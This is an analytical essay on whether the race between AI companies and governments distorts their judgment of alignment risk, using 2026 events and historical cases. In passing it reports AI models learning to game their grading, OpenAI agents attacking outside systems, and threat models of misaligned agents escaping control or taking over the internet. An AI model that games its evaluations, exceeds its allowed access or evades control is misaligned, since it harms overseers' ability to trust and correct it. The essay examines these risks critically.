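On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of racing toward self-improving AI and gambling with people's lives. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his claim that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people express fear privately.

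Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic backed Coxon in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. He thought the company was trying its best but wrote that it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads its work on scalable oversight, wrote that the more senior employees are generally more concerned. The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *I Agree With Jacob* that Amodei, the chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

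Some current and former OpenAI staff are worried too. Hours before Coxon resigned, Aidan Clark, OpenAI's vice president of research, wrote that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who helped pioneer training AI from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *"Sock puppets"* (2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

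Not all insiders agree about the risks. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued on Lex Fridman's podcast that people overstate the catastrophic ones. According to *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), he reasons that developers will improve AI gradually and find countermeasures as problems arise, much as spam filters followed spam. In the anonymous interviews by Field and colleagues, one researcher at a frontier company likewise expected AI to automate research gradually rather than in a sudden leap.

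Insiders' estimates vary widely, and they are estimates of different things. The table draws on VandeHei and Allen, Field, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

| Who | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, then at Meta | Effectively zero | An existential catastrophe from AI |
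| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% | Something going "catastrophically wrong" on the scale of civilization |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | AI killing all humans within a decade |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly at OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Human extinction, with no date given |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Human extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
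| Roman Yampolskiy, an academic | 99% | An existential catastrophe from AI |

How optimistic insiders look depends on the comparison. Hubinger's figure is at least twice the 5 percent that the typical AI researcher gave in 2023, even though it covers only ten years. Compared with Yampolskiy, though, he is an optimist. Except for LeCun, none of these people can easily be described as denying the danger.

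Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thinks researchers at these companies see the hazards clearly and carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He did notice some distortion in how rivals were viewed, telling Mills (2026) in *Scoop* that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help to justify pushing ahead.

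#### Public optimism and private fear

If Coxon is right that executives sound calmer than they feel, some of what looks like motivated reasoning is tact or salesmanship. Outsiders can't check the claim because Coxon named no executives. But VandeHei and Allen spent months talking with dozens of people inside the companies and found them increasingly frightened. The researchers in the anonymous interviews also had little to gain from exaggerating.

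However, people may not be sincere even in private. At companies whose leaders encourage talk of these dangers, expressing fear may be the easiest way to fit in, and someone who thought alignment was going well might keep quiet. Marks's remark about senior staff is some evidence against the claim, since people with more at stake should be more optimistic if the claim is true. But it is only his impression, and senior staff may have seen more of the evidence or joined when the company mainly attracted worried people.

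#### Fear of disaster is not the same as pessimism about alignment

People can underestimate how hard alignment is and still expect a disaster. In the basic race model, teams that underestimated the difficulty by a fifth expected more risk than teams that judged it correctly, because they knew everyone would be careless. Williams's 70 percent assumes no regulation or coordinated slowdown, so it may reflect his expectations of the companies as much as his view of the technical problem.

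Hubinger's admission that there is no plan is more informative than his percentage, because it concerns alignment directly. Views on how long the work would take also help answer the question. Amodei, who is in the race, hopes an extra year or two would help a great deal, whereas Lifland, an outside forecaster, thinks the work needs many years. This fits the claim that people building AI are more optimistic about alignment, but the two may have different reductions in risk in mind, and two people are too few to generalize from.

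### A bigger prize and a bigger danger

The surveys and interviews run against the simplest form of the claim, which predicts that people who expect the most from winning will worry least about alignment. Among the researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues, 5 percent of those who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 percent of the others. The group that thought AGI inevitable was also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. LeCun doubts the danger, but he also expects that nobody will gain a lasting decisive advantage, because breakthroughs will spread through the industry too quickly.

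This is evidence against the simplest form of the claim, but a subtler form could still be true. Anyone who expects AI to become enormously powerful will think that both the prize and the danger are large. Suppose outsiders who expect an ordinary technology put the chance of disaster at 1 percent. Developers who expect superintelligence would put it at 50 percent if they read the evidence fairly, but the hope of winning lowers their estimate to 30 percent. A survey would find that the developers' estimate was thirty times the outsiders', even though the race had led the developers to underestimate the danger by two fifths.

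Detecting that would require comparing people who expect equally powerful AI but differ in what they stand to gain from it. Former employees are an obvious group to compare, and Irving, who has left two of the leading companies, gives a much higher figure than Hubinger. But people who are already worried are more likely to leave, and Williams gave a higher figure than Irving while working at OpenAI. A handful of public statements can't settle the question.

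### Whose motives?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think people put too much weight on incentives when explaining developers' views, even though they also think building superintelligence with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The evidence above gives some support to their view of incentives. Academics, who have much less to gain from winning the race, were no more worried than people at frontier companies in the interviews, and industry and academic experts gave similar answers in Field's survey. People seem able to think alignment is easy without a financial stake in an AI company.

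Academics may also have motives for playing down the danger. One researcher at a frontier company told Field and colleagues that people in academia can't talk about an intelligence explosion for fear of losing funding. Another participant said that anyone who raised it there risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". If they are right, company staff and academics may both be biased, which complicates comparisons between them.

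Critics make the opposite charge against people who warn of disaster, whose incomes and reputations are also at stake. Safety organizations raise money from donors who think the problem is serious, and an author who has predicted extinction for years would be embarrassed if alignment turned out to be easy. Companies may profit from alarm too. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that extinction warnings can advertise the technology's power. VandeHei and Allen report a suspicion that Anthropic and OpenAI want to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would favor them over smaller rivals.

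This explanation works better for some warnings than for others. A customer might be impressed that a product is powerful enough to be dangerous, but is unlikely to be impressed that its maker has no plan for controlling its successors. Coxon told Mills that he gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving two months before they would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which he had also accused of acting irresponsibly. It is unclear whether his warning raised or lowered the value of those shares, so it is hard to know which way they might have biased him and to correct for it.

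Even a motive that clearly pushes one way doesn't show that the person is wrong. Suppose a listener begins by thinking that alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. She consults a neutral expert, who calls it easy 80 percent of the time if it is easy and 30 percent of the time if it is hard. She also consults an executive with a large stake in optimism, who calls it easy 95 percent of the time if it is easy and 75 percent if it is hard. Their answers should change her confidence as follows:

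| What she hears | From the neutral expert | From the executive |
|---|---|---|
| "Alignment is easy" | 73% confident that it is easy | 56% confident that it is easy |
| "Alignment is hard" | 78% confident that it is hard | 83% confident that it is hard |

Because the executive has a motive to reassure, her reassurance is almost no evidence either way, and it barely changes the listener's view of how hard alignment is. If the executive says instead that alignment is hard, the listener should take her more seriously than the neutral expert, because she is speaking against her own interest. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's warnings carry weight if the company profits from optimism, and much less if Serazio is right that alarm sells.

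People's motives are also a poor substitute for examining their arguments. Koçak and colleagues used language models to break down what the podcast's guests said about AI into premises and conclusions, and had people check a sample. On existential risk, the guests disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what causes what, and much less about current facts or values. LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable and largely agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects developers to fix problems as they appear, while Yampolskiy thinks they may not get a second chance. A record of how often developers notice misbehavior before it does damage would help test LeCun's view.

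## How have AI companies' safety decisions responded to competition?

AI companies publish rules for handling the dangers of AI and revise them as the race goes on. A company that relaxes its precautions under pressure from rivals may have come to think the danger is smaller, as the claim about winner-take-all races predicts, or it may see the same danger as before and accept more of it. In the best-documented cases, companies have openly changed their rules to allow more risk without claiming that the danger is smaller.

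Competition has sometimes made companies more careful. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risks, in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar rules within months. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top" and gives an example from hiring. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. This is Anthropic's own account, and its rivals may have had other reasons to write safety rules. But all three companies soon added exceptions to their rules.

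### Permission to match a careless rival

Between October 2024 and April 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each wrote in their safety frameworks that a rival's conduct could affect which safeguards the company used. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) traces how the wording changed. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no such provision in their first frameworks. Anthropic had previously allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. By October 2025, at least six of the 13 organizations with published safety frameworks compared their own risks in some way with those of competitors' models.

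| Company | Date | Wording | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2024, kept in May 2025 | If a rival passes a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" | Anthropic's own addition to the risk "would be small" |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | If a rival develops or releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" | The rival would limit how far OpenAI's safeguards could reduce the risk |
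| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Security may change for a model without "capabilities meaningfully different from other publicly available models" that have weaker security | Stronger security would then bring little benefit |

In the February 2025 version of its safety framework, Google DeepMind wrote that whether it followed its own protocols might depend on whether other developers did the same. It removed that sentence in September, but still maintains that some measures do little good unless the whole industry adopts them.

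OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the most detailed conditions for weakening safeguards in response to a rival. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done, conclude that weaker safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also stay more protective than the rival and share information to back that up. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism anyway. In 2026, OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

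The last condition prevents less than it seems. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, OpenAI's scored 8, and a rival released an equally dangerous model whose safeguards scored 3. OpenAI could lower its safeguards to 4 if it judged that the overall risk would hardly rise. If other companies with similar rules did the same, the least careful company would set the standard for everyone, as Williams and colleagues warn.

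Rivals can influence OpenAI's decisions even if it never invokes the clause. Before a release, an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, considering among other factors how much risk other companies' models already create. OpenAI's leadership then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. It can do so without the group's participation, but the board can reverse its decision.

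OpenAI added this clause without playing down the danger. In the same document, it wrote that it was "on the cusp" of systems that would soon be able to create a meaningful risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In the clause, OpenAI assumes that a careless rival has made the world more dangerous, but changes how much of that danger it considers itself responsible for preventing.

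### Why the exception fits misalignment badly

The companies' reasoning makes the most sense for deliberate misuse. A terrorist who can already get help from one unguarded model may gain little from a second. Williams and colleagues have doubts even here, because the terrorist may not know which model is the most dangerous, or may get further by using two models together.

The reasoning is much weaker for misaligned AI, since each new system is another chance for something to go wrong. Williams and colleagues point out that if one model has a 1 percent chance of escaping control, a second such model could double that chance. Ten of them would raise it to almost 10 percent if the risks were independent. A company that thought alignment was hard would therefore have good reason not to use the exception for this danger. Yet OpenAI's clause, as written, also covers AI that improves itself. Unless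 it uses the exception, OpenAI promises to halt development of any model that can fully automate AI research until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

Small increases in risk can also add up. Suppose a reckless company has created a 10 percent chance of disaster, and five others each add one percentage point because they consider it negligible. The total risk is then about 15 percent.

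To use the exception, a company would have to compare its rival's safeguards with its own, but it would know little about its rival's. Companies keep some safeguards secret, and their announcements may exaggerate what their models can do. Williams and colleagues think that bias could lead a company to overrate its own safety measures or underrate its rivals', and that competition could make this worse. They give no example. But if a race did distort belief in this way, a company could save money on safety by adopting the convenient belief that its rival was reckless, without deciding that alignment was easy.

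### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) contained a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced that commitment with two lists: safety measures it plans to take whatever its rivals do, and more ambitious measures it recommends for the whole industry but won't commit to taking alone.

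Competition was clearly part of the reason. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor quotes an executive who told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In its announcement, Anthropic gave three reasons:

- Tests often couldn't establish whether a model had reached a dangerous level, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act.
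- Governments had come to care more about competitiveness and growth than about safety.
- One company might be unable to meet the highest standards on its own. Anthropic cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

Anthropic gave up its promise because of what it expected rivals to do, not because the danger had turned out to be smaller. On biological weapons, it wrote that it could no longer make a strong case that the risk from its models was low, though it couldn't make a strong case that the risk was high either. It also argued that pausing alone might be harmful. In a July revision of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company reasons that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. It adds that "this situation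 has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

The belief that "rivals will do it anyway" can excuse racing no matter how hard alignment is. It may well be true, but it is also convenient for a company that wants to keep going, and Anthropic adopted it before any rival's actions had tested it.

In May 2025, Anthropic couldn't determine whether its new model Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for stricter protections against chemical and biological weapons. It applied the protections anyway, rather than interpreting the uncertainty in its own favor. But it could do so at what it later called "reasonable costs", whereas the measures it stopped promising in 2026 might have been impossible without help. This suggests that commercial pressure affected what Anthropic would promise more than how it interpreted its test results, although one favorable example can't establish much.

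Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. He also records the worry that if Anthropic can't make such a commitment, nobody else will. The new policy does commit Anthropic to following the industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. A company would write its rules that way if it saw the race as a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

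### Faster safety reviews

The evidence that companies have shortened their safety testing is thinner. The Decoder mentions reports from shortly before OpenAI released its April 2025 framework that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The framework offers an innocent explanation, which is that OpenAI was releasing better models more often and so was turning to automated tests that could keep up, with occasional deeper reviews. OpenAI also deprioritized safety drills in favor of continuous testing.

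A shorter safety review is a weaker precaution only if it misses problems that a longer one would have caught, and automation might let a company run the same checks in much less time. Even if OpenAI's reviews did get worse, that wouldn't show what its staff believed. They might have thought the remaining danger was small, or been worried but had a launch date to meet.

### A year of calls to slow down

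At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis and Amodei said they would prefer a pause if everyone paused. Amodei didn't expect one, and Fudenberg and Koh quote him as saying that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" for both sides to slow down. The following month, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. This was consistent with Amodei's position at Davos, since he had endorsed a pause only if rivals joined it.

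In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei wrote that he had become convinced "over the last few months" that AI capabilities had to advance more slowly. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents as misaligned as OpenAI's had been that summer, but more capable, could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He argued that researchers could now learn a great deal from extra time.

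Two days later, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that other leaders, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, had expressed support for a slowdown. Hassabis also expressed support. Fudenberg and Koh note that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development.

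Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed to slow it down. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public and telling people about a potential market of $30 trillion. A slowdown that preserved the companies' order would benefit the leader, so Amodei's proposal is weaker evidence of fear than it would have been from someone in last place. This doesn't explain why Altman and Musk agreed with him, unless they expected the slowdown to help them catch up, though their support didn't commit them to anything.

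Publicly agreeing on a slowdown carried legal risks for AI companies. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had already warned that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Companies that worry about alignment may therefore still fail to slow down together because they also fear legal action.

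On September 29, five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan notes that the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. Several of these companies' leaders had endorsed a slower pace less than three weeks before the signing.

Anthropic went further on its own. On November 30, Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data.) He said that Anthropic wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" and that no incident had prompted the decision (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). According to Rojas (2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude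 model pretraining to January*), it also moved more than 100 technical employees from improving its models' capabilities to working on alignment and other safety projects. Customers could still use its existing models.

### Six weeks or three days?

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead.

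Lifland reports a much smaller effect. In the AI Futures Project's modeling, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues while the training run is delayed. On these figures, delaying the run by two to three weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by about one day.

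Lifland expects more from another Anthropic measure, an experiment in which the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capability research. The table compares the measures, assuming companies maintain the waiting periods throughout the takeoff.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
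| 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei proposes for legislation | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates for the longer wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Lifland would still like the wait to be longer.

If the training delay sets Anthropic back only a few days, it has also given up much less than six weeks of its lead. Amodei mainly wanted time to make the next model harder to steal and better aligned, and a model trained under better conditions could be safer even if it arrived on the same day. The estimate of 2 to 3 days measures only how much the delay slows AI progress, so it doesn't include any safety gain in Anthropic's next model.

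One reading of this record is that a company can act on a belief that alignment is hard while still in a race. Anthropic applied expensive protections when it wasn't sure it needed them, brought in outside evaluators, reassigned staff and held back a training run when nothing had gone wrong. The other reading is that concern has hardly slowed anyone down. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, six companies signed an accord that doesn't limit the pace of development, and Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable".

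The second reading seems right about speed so far, and the first is right that a company can race without denying the danger. Companies have more readily accepted precautions that don't set them back much against rivals. Companies that judge the difficulty of alignment correctly but don't trust their rivals to follow would be expected to act the same way. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company that would be better off if both sides slowed down can still do worse by slowing down alone. A company's refusal to slow down much is therefore poor evidence that it thinks alignment is easy.

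Amodei writes that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". If this promise is sincere, it gives everyone at the company a reason to keep believing that alignment is feasible, because their work depends on that belief. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Lifland, who thinks alignment needs many years of work, would pause AI research as soon as possible while the US tried to negotiate with China.

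### Why the effect of belief stays hidden

Too much changed in 2026 to say what role beliefs about the danger played. Between February and November, AI progress sped up, OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems, rival leaders endorsed a slowdown, and Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. The faster progress and the attacks gave Amodei good reasons to think the danger was greater. The rivals' endorsements and the planned share sale could have made a delay more attractive even if his view had not changed. A company can slow down with less fear of falling behind when its rivals say they want to slow down too, and a reputation for safety may please customers and recruits.

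The policies make it hard to distinguish a company's estimate of the danger from its tolerance for it. Suppose a company will train a new model only if it puts the chance of disaster below 3 percent. It estimates 4 percent, so it waits. Six months later, it goes ahead with the same safeguards. It may have lowered its estimate to 2 percent or raised its limit to 5 percent. Only a lower estimate would mean that the company thinks alignment is easier, but outsiders couldn't tell which had changed, because companies write their limits in words such as "small" and "sufficiently minimize".

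Anthropic now plans to publish a Risk Report every three to six months assessing the overall risk from its models. If each report quantified that risk in the same way, readers could check whether the estimates fell when a rival caught up, even though no reassuring evidence had appeared. They still couldn't see how the same assessors would have judged the same model if Anthropic had no rivals.

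## Have governments misjudged danger under rivalry?

A government in a race can overestimate how close its rival is to winning or how safe its own project is. Only the second error could be an underestimate of how hard alignment is, but either can lead a government to race when it should hold back.

Suppose a government counts an AI catastrophe as a loss of 100 and domination by a rival as a loss of 50. It believes that holding back would raise the chance of domination by 30 percentage points, an expected loss of 15, and that racing would raise the chance of catastrophe by 10 points, an expected loss of 10. So it races. If holding back would really raise the chance of domination by only 10 points, racing is a mistake. Racing is also a mistake if the government is right about its rival but racing would really raise the chance of catastrophe by 20 points. Better intelligence about the rival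 could correct the first error but not the second.

Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* (2022) uses the Manhattan Project and the "missile gap" to warn AI researchers against overestimating a rival. The Space Shuttle is a better example of people underestimating the danger of their own project.

### The bomb Germany wasn't building

The American atomic bomb project grew out of fear of a German one. In June 1942, the physicist Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones were due. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, points out that Compton had no access to intelligence about the German work. He assumed, correctly, that German physicists knew what the Americans knew. But they thought a bomb would take an immense effort, and at about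 that time Germany decided not to make it a priority. Wellerstein considers Compton's fear genuine but also "self-serving", because it helped him argue for speeding up his own project.

The Allies took years to give up the idea of a German bomb:

| Date | What the Allies thought |
|---|---|
| June 1942 | Compton fears German bombs within a year or so |
| End of 1943 | British intelligence concludes that the German program is going nowhere |
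| January 1944 | General Leslie Groves, who runs the American project, agrees that a German bomb is unlikely but won't treat this as final |
| February 1944 | Secretary of War Henry Stimson tells members of Congress that "we are probably in a race" |
| June 1944 | Stimson describes the race to some of the same members in the past tense |
| November 1944 | Samuel Goudsmit, who leads the scientific search in Europe, concludes that Germany has no bomb and won't have one soon |
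| Spring 1945 | Allied troops seize the German materials and scientists, which settles the matter |

The US tested its first bomb in July 1945, eight months after Goudsmit's discovery.

Groves was right that failing to find a project doesn't prove there isn't one, but he set a standard of proof that the Allies could hardly meet before Germany surrendered. Wellerstein thinks the uncertainty was convenient for Groves, because a German bomb was so unacceptable that even the possibility of one could justify nearly anything. A government that fears a rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage could reason the same way.

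By then the project also had other purposes. Joseph Rotblat, in *Rotblat Account*, recalls Groves remarking over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat left at the end of that year, and a security official made him promise not to tell his colleagues why. When he asked other scientists why they stayed, they most often said they were curious to see whether the theory worked. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

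None of these reasons required anyone to think the bomb was safer than it was. The case shows that a project can continue after the race that justified it is over, which is a reason to doubt that AI companies would slow down if they learned China wasn't racing. The case is weaker evidence that starting the project was a mistake. In reply to a reader, Belfield agreed that the scientists' decision was defensible given what they knew between 1939 and 1942.

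### Would the bomb ignite the atmosphere?

The same project shows that people in a race do not always ignore the worst dangers of their own work. At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion could heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. The fusion would release more energy, heat more air, and perhaps burn the whole atmosphere. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes how J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be the project's scientific director, traveled to discuss this with Compton. They concluded that physicists would need experiments to rule it out.

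Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division, estimated that the explosion would be neither hot enough nor dense enough to ignite the atmosphere. But the US tested the bomb before anyone had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. A year later, Teller and two colleagues set out the full argument and found that the hot air would always lose more energy as radiation than fusion would add. Physicists at Oak Ridge measured the reaction in the 1950s and found it even less likely than Teller had assumed.

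Compton told the writer Pearl Buck in 1959 that he would have accepted a risk of no more than about three chances in a million, as Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* recounts. Bethe told John Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* that during the test he was completely certain the atmosphere would not ignite and was thinking about whether a part he had helped design would fail.

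So people who believed they were racing Hitler took an outlandish danger seriously and did the calculation. But they understood the physics well enough to compare the energy gained with the energy lost, and nobody knows how to do a similar calculation for a misaligned AI.

If Compton and Amodei meant what they said, AI companies also seem to be knowingly running a far larger risk than Compton would accept. Amodei's lowest estimate of the chance that AI goes catastrophically wrong, 10 percent, is more than 30,000 times Compton's limit. The comparison is rough, because Compton was talking about the end of the Earth and may have remembered himself as more cautious than he was.

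Germany may have faced the same question. According to Belfield, one reason it didn't pursue a bomb was that Werner Heisenberg, its leading nuclear physicist, couldn't guarantee that the atmosphere wouldn't ignite. The other reasons were that a bomb would come too late for the war and would use materials and workers that Germany needed elsewhere. Those other reasons would probably have been enough on their own. If the fear did matter, then the less worried side went ahead, although it was right that the atmosphere wouldn't ignite.

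### The missile gap

In August 1957, the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States. Sputnik followed in October. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), an internal CIA history, dates American fears of falling behind in missiles to 1957. In the summer of 1958, Daniel Ellsberg, then a young analyst at RAND, read secret predictions that the Soviets might have several hundred ICBMs as early as 1959 and thousands in the 1960s. An official estimate from 1959 was lower but still projected 140 to 200 on launchers by mid-1961.

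In September 1961, American intelligence cut its estimate of current Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 long-range missile launchers. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* attributes this "sharp downward revision" to new information. Ellsberg remembered an even lower count of four Soviet missiles, against about 40 American ones, so the United States was ahead on either figure.

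The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* calls the earlier estimates "reasonable, although erroneous", but the agency is judging its own work. The error did have honest causes. The Soviets hid their missiles, and their leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted of turning them out "like sausages". Satellite photographs eventually helped correct the estimates. The CIA's *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* (1968) adds that people compared what the Soviets might build with what the US planned to build, which made the gap look larger.

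However, British analysts had much the same raw intelligence and made better estimates of the Soviet ICBM force than the Americans did. They did relatively poorly on medium-range missiles, where new evidence strongly supported the American figures, according to the September 1961 document. So each country did worse on the missiles that threatened it most. Two cases are very few, and the analysts may have started from different assumptions, but one would expect this sort of pattern if fear affected how they read the evidence.

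If fear did play a part, it had the opposite effect from the one in the electric shock experiments, where people tended to overlook what they were afraid of. American analysts saw a threat that wasn't there. Unlike the people waiting for a shock, they could also do something about what they feared. A higher estimate of Soviet forces strengthened the case for American missiles, and Belfield notes that officials sidelined doubters in the Army and Navy. An organization can benefit from alarm about a rival as well as from reassurance about its own project.

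Ellsberg came to think that the false belief in a missile gap was connected to underestimating the danger of American weapons, although the first error isn't direct evidence of the second. He wrote that he and his colleagues had worked obsessively on an illusory threat, which distracted them from the real dangers of an arms race that they were making worse. An AI adviser who spends all day on what China might do could likewise have no time left for alignment. Ellsberg's account is one man's view of his own past, though, and someone can worry about two things at once.

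Belfield's cases can't show that governments usually overestimate their rivals because, as he says in reply to a critic, he chose them as cautionary tales. He also mentions a case where the US underestimated its rival. It thought the Soviets would need ten years to build an atomic bomb, but they tested one four years after the war.

The comparison with China is also imperfect. Germany had a small research program, and the Soviets had a handful of missiles. China has AI models that anyone can test, and the best of them are about three months behind the best public American ones. American officials can therefore see roughly how capable their rival is. But they may be misjudging whether the Chinese government is trying to build superintelligence, and what it would do if the US slowed down.

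### NASA without a rival

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he found that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight. NASA's managers put it at 1 in 100,000, which would mean NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one. Two Shuttles were eventually lost in 135 flights, so the engineers were about right.

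People also disagreed widely about the main engines alone:

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall center | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

The engineers disagreed with each other about the danger, not just with the managers. The manufacturer's engineers were about 30 times as optimistic as NASA's, and the outsider was the most pessimistic. This fits the idea that people with more at stake see less danger, but the four groups may also have had different information.

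Feynman describes how officials explained away the danger. Hot gas had eroded some of the rubber rings that sealed the joints in the booster rockets, in one case to a third of the ring's radius. Tests had shown that a ring failed only when the damage was three times as deep, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". But the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all. Feynman compares this to a bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, which means the design has failed even though the bridge hasn't collapsed.

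Officials changed what counted as failure in the engines. NASA originally approved a part for a given time only if two samples had run for twice as long without failing. When turbine blades began to crack, it set the limit at 1,375 seconds, the point at which inspectors had found a crack. Officials also argued that a cracked blade hadn't failed unless it broke, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

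AI companies have mostly behaved differently from NASA so far. Anthropic openly cited its rivals when it dropped its promise to pause. A company fooling itself as NASA did would keep its promise but redefine misbehavior, perhaps by deciding that an AI agent that broke into an outside system had not really escaped control because it did little damage. Amodei instead treated such attacks in the summer of 2026 as a warning about more capable systems.

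Feynman suggests that the managers may have exaggerated the Shuttle's safety to keep the government's money coming, or that they may have believed their own figure because they hardly communicated with their engineers. He doesn't decide between the two explanations.

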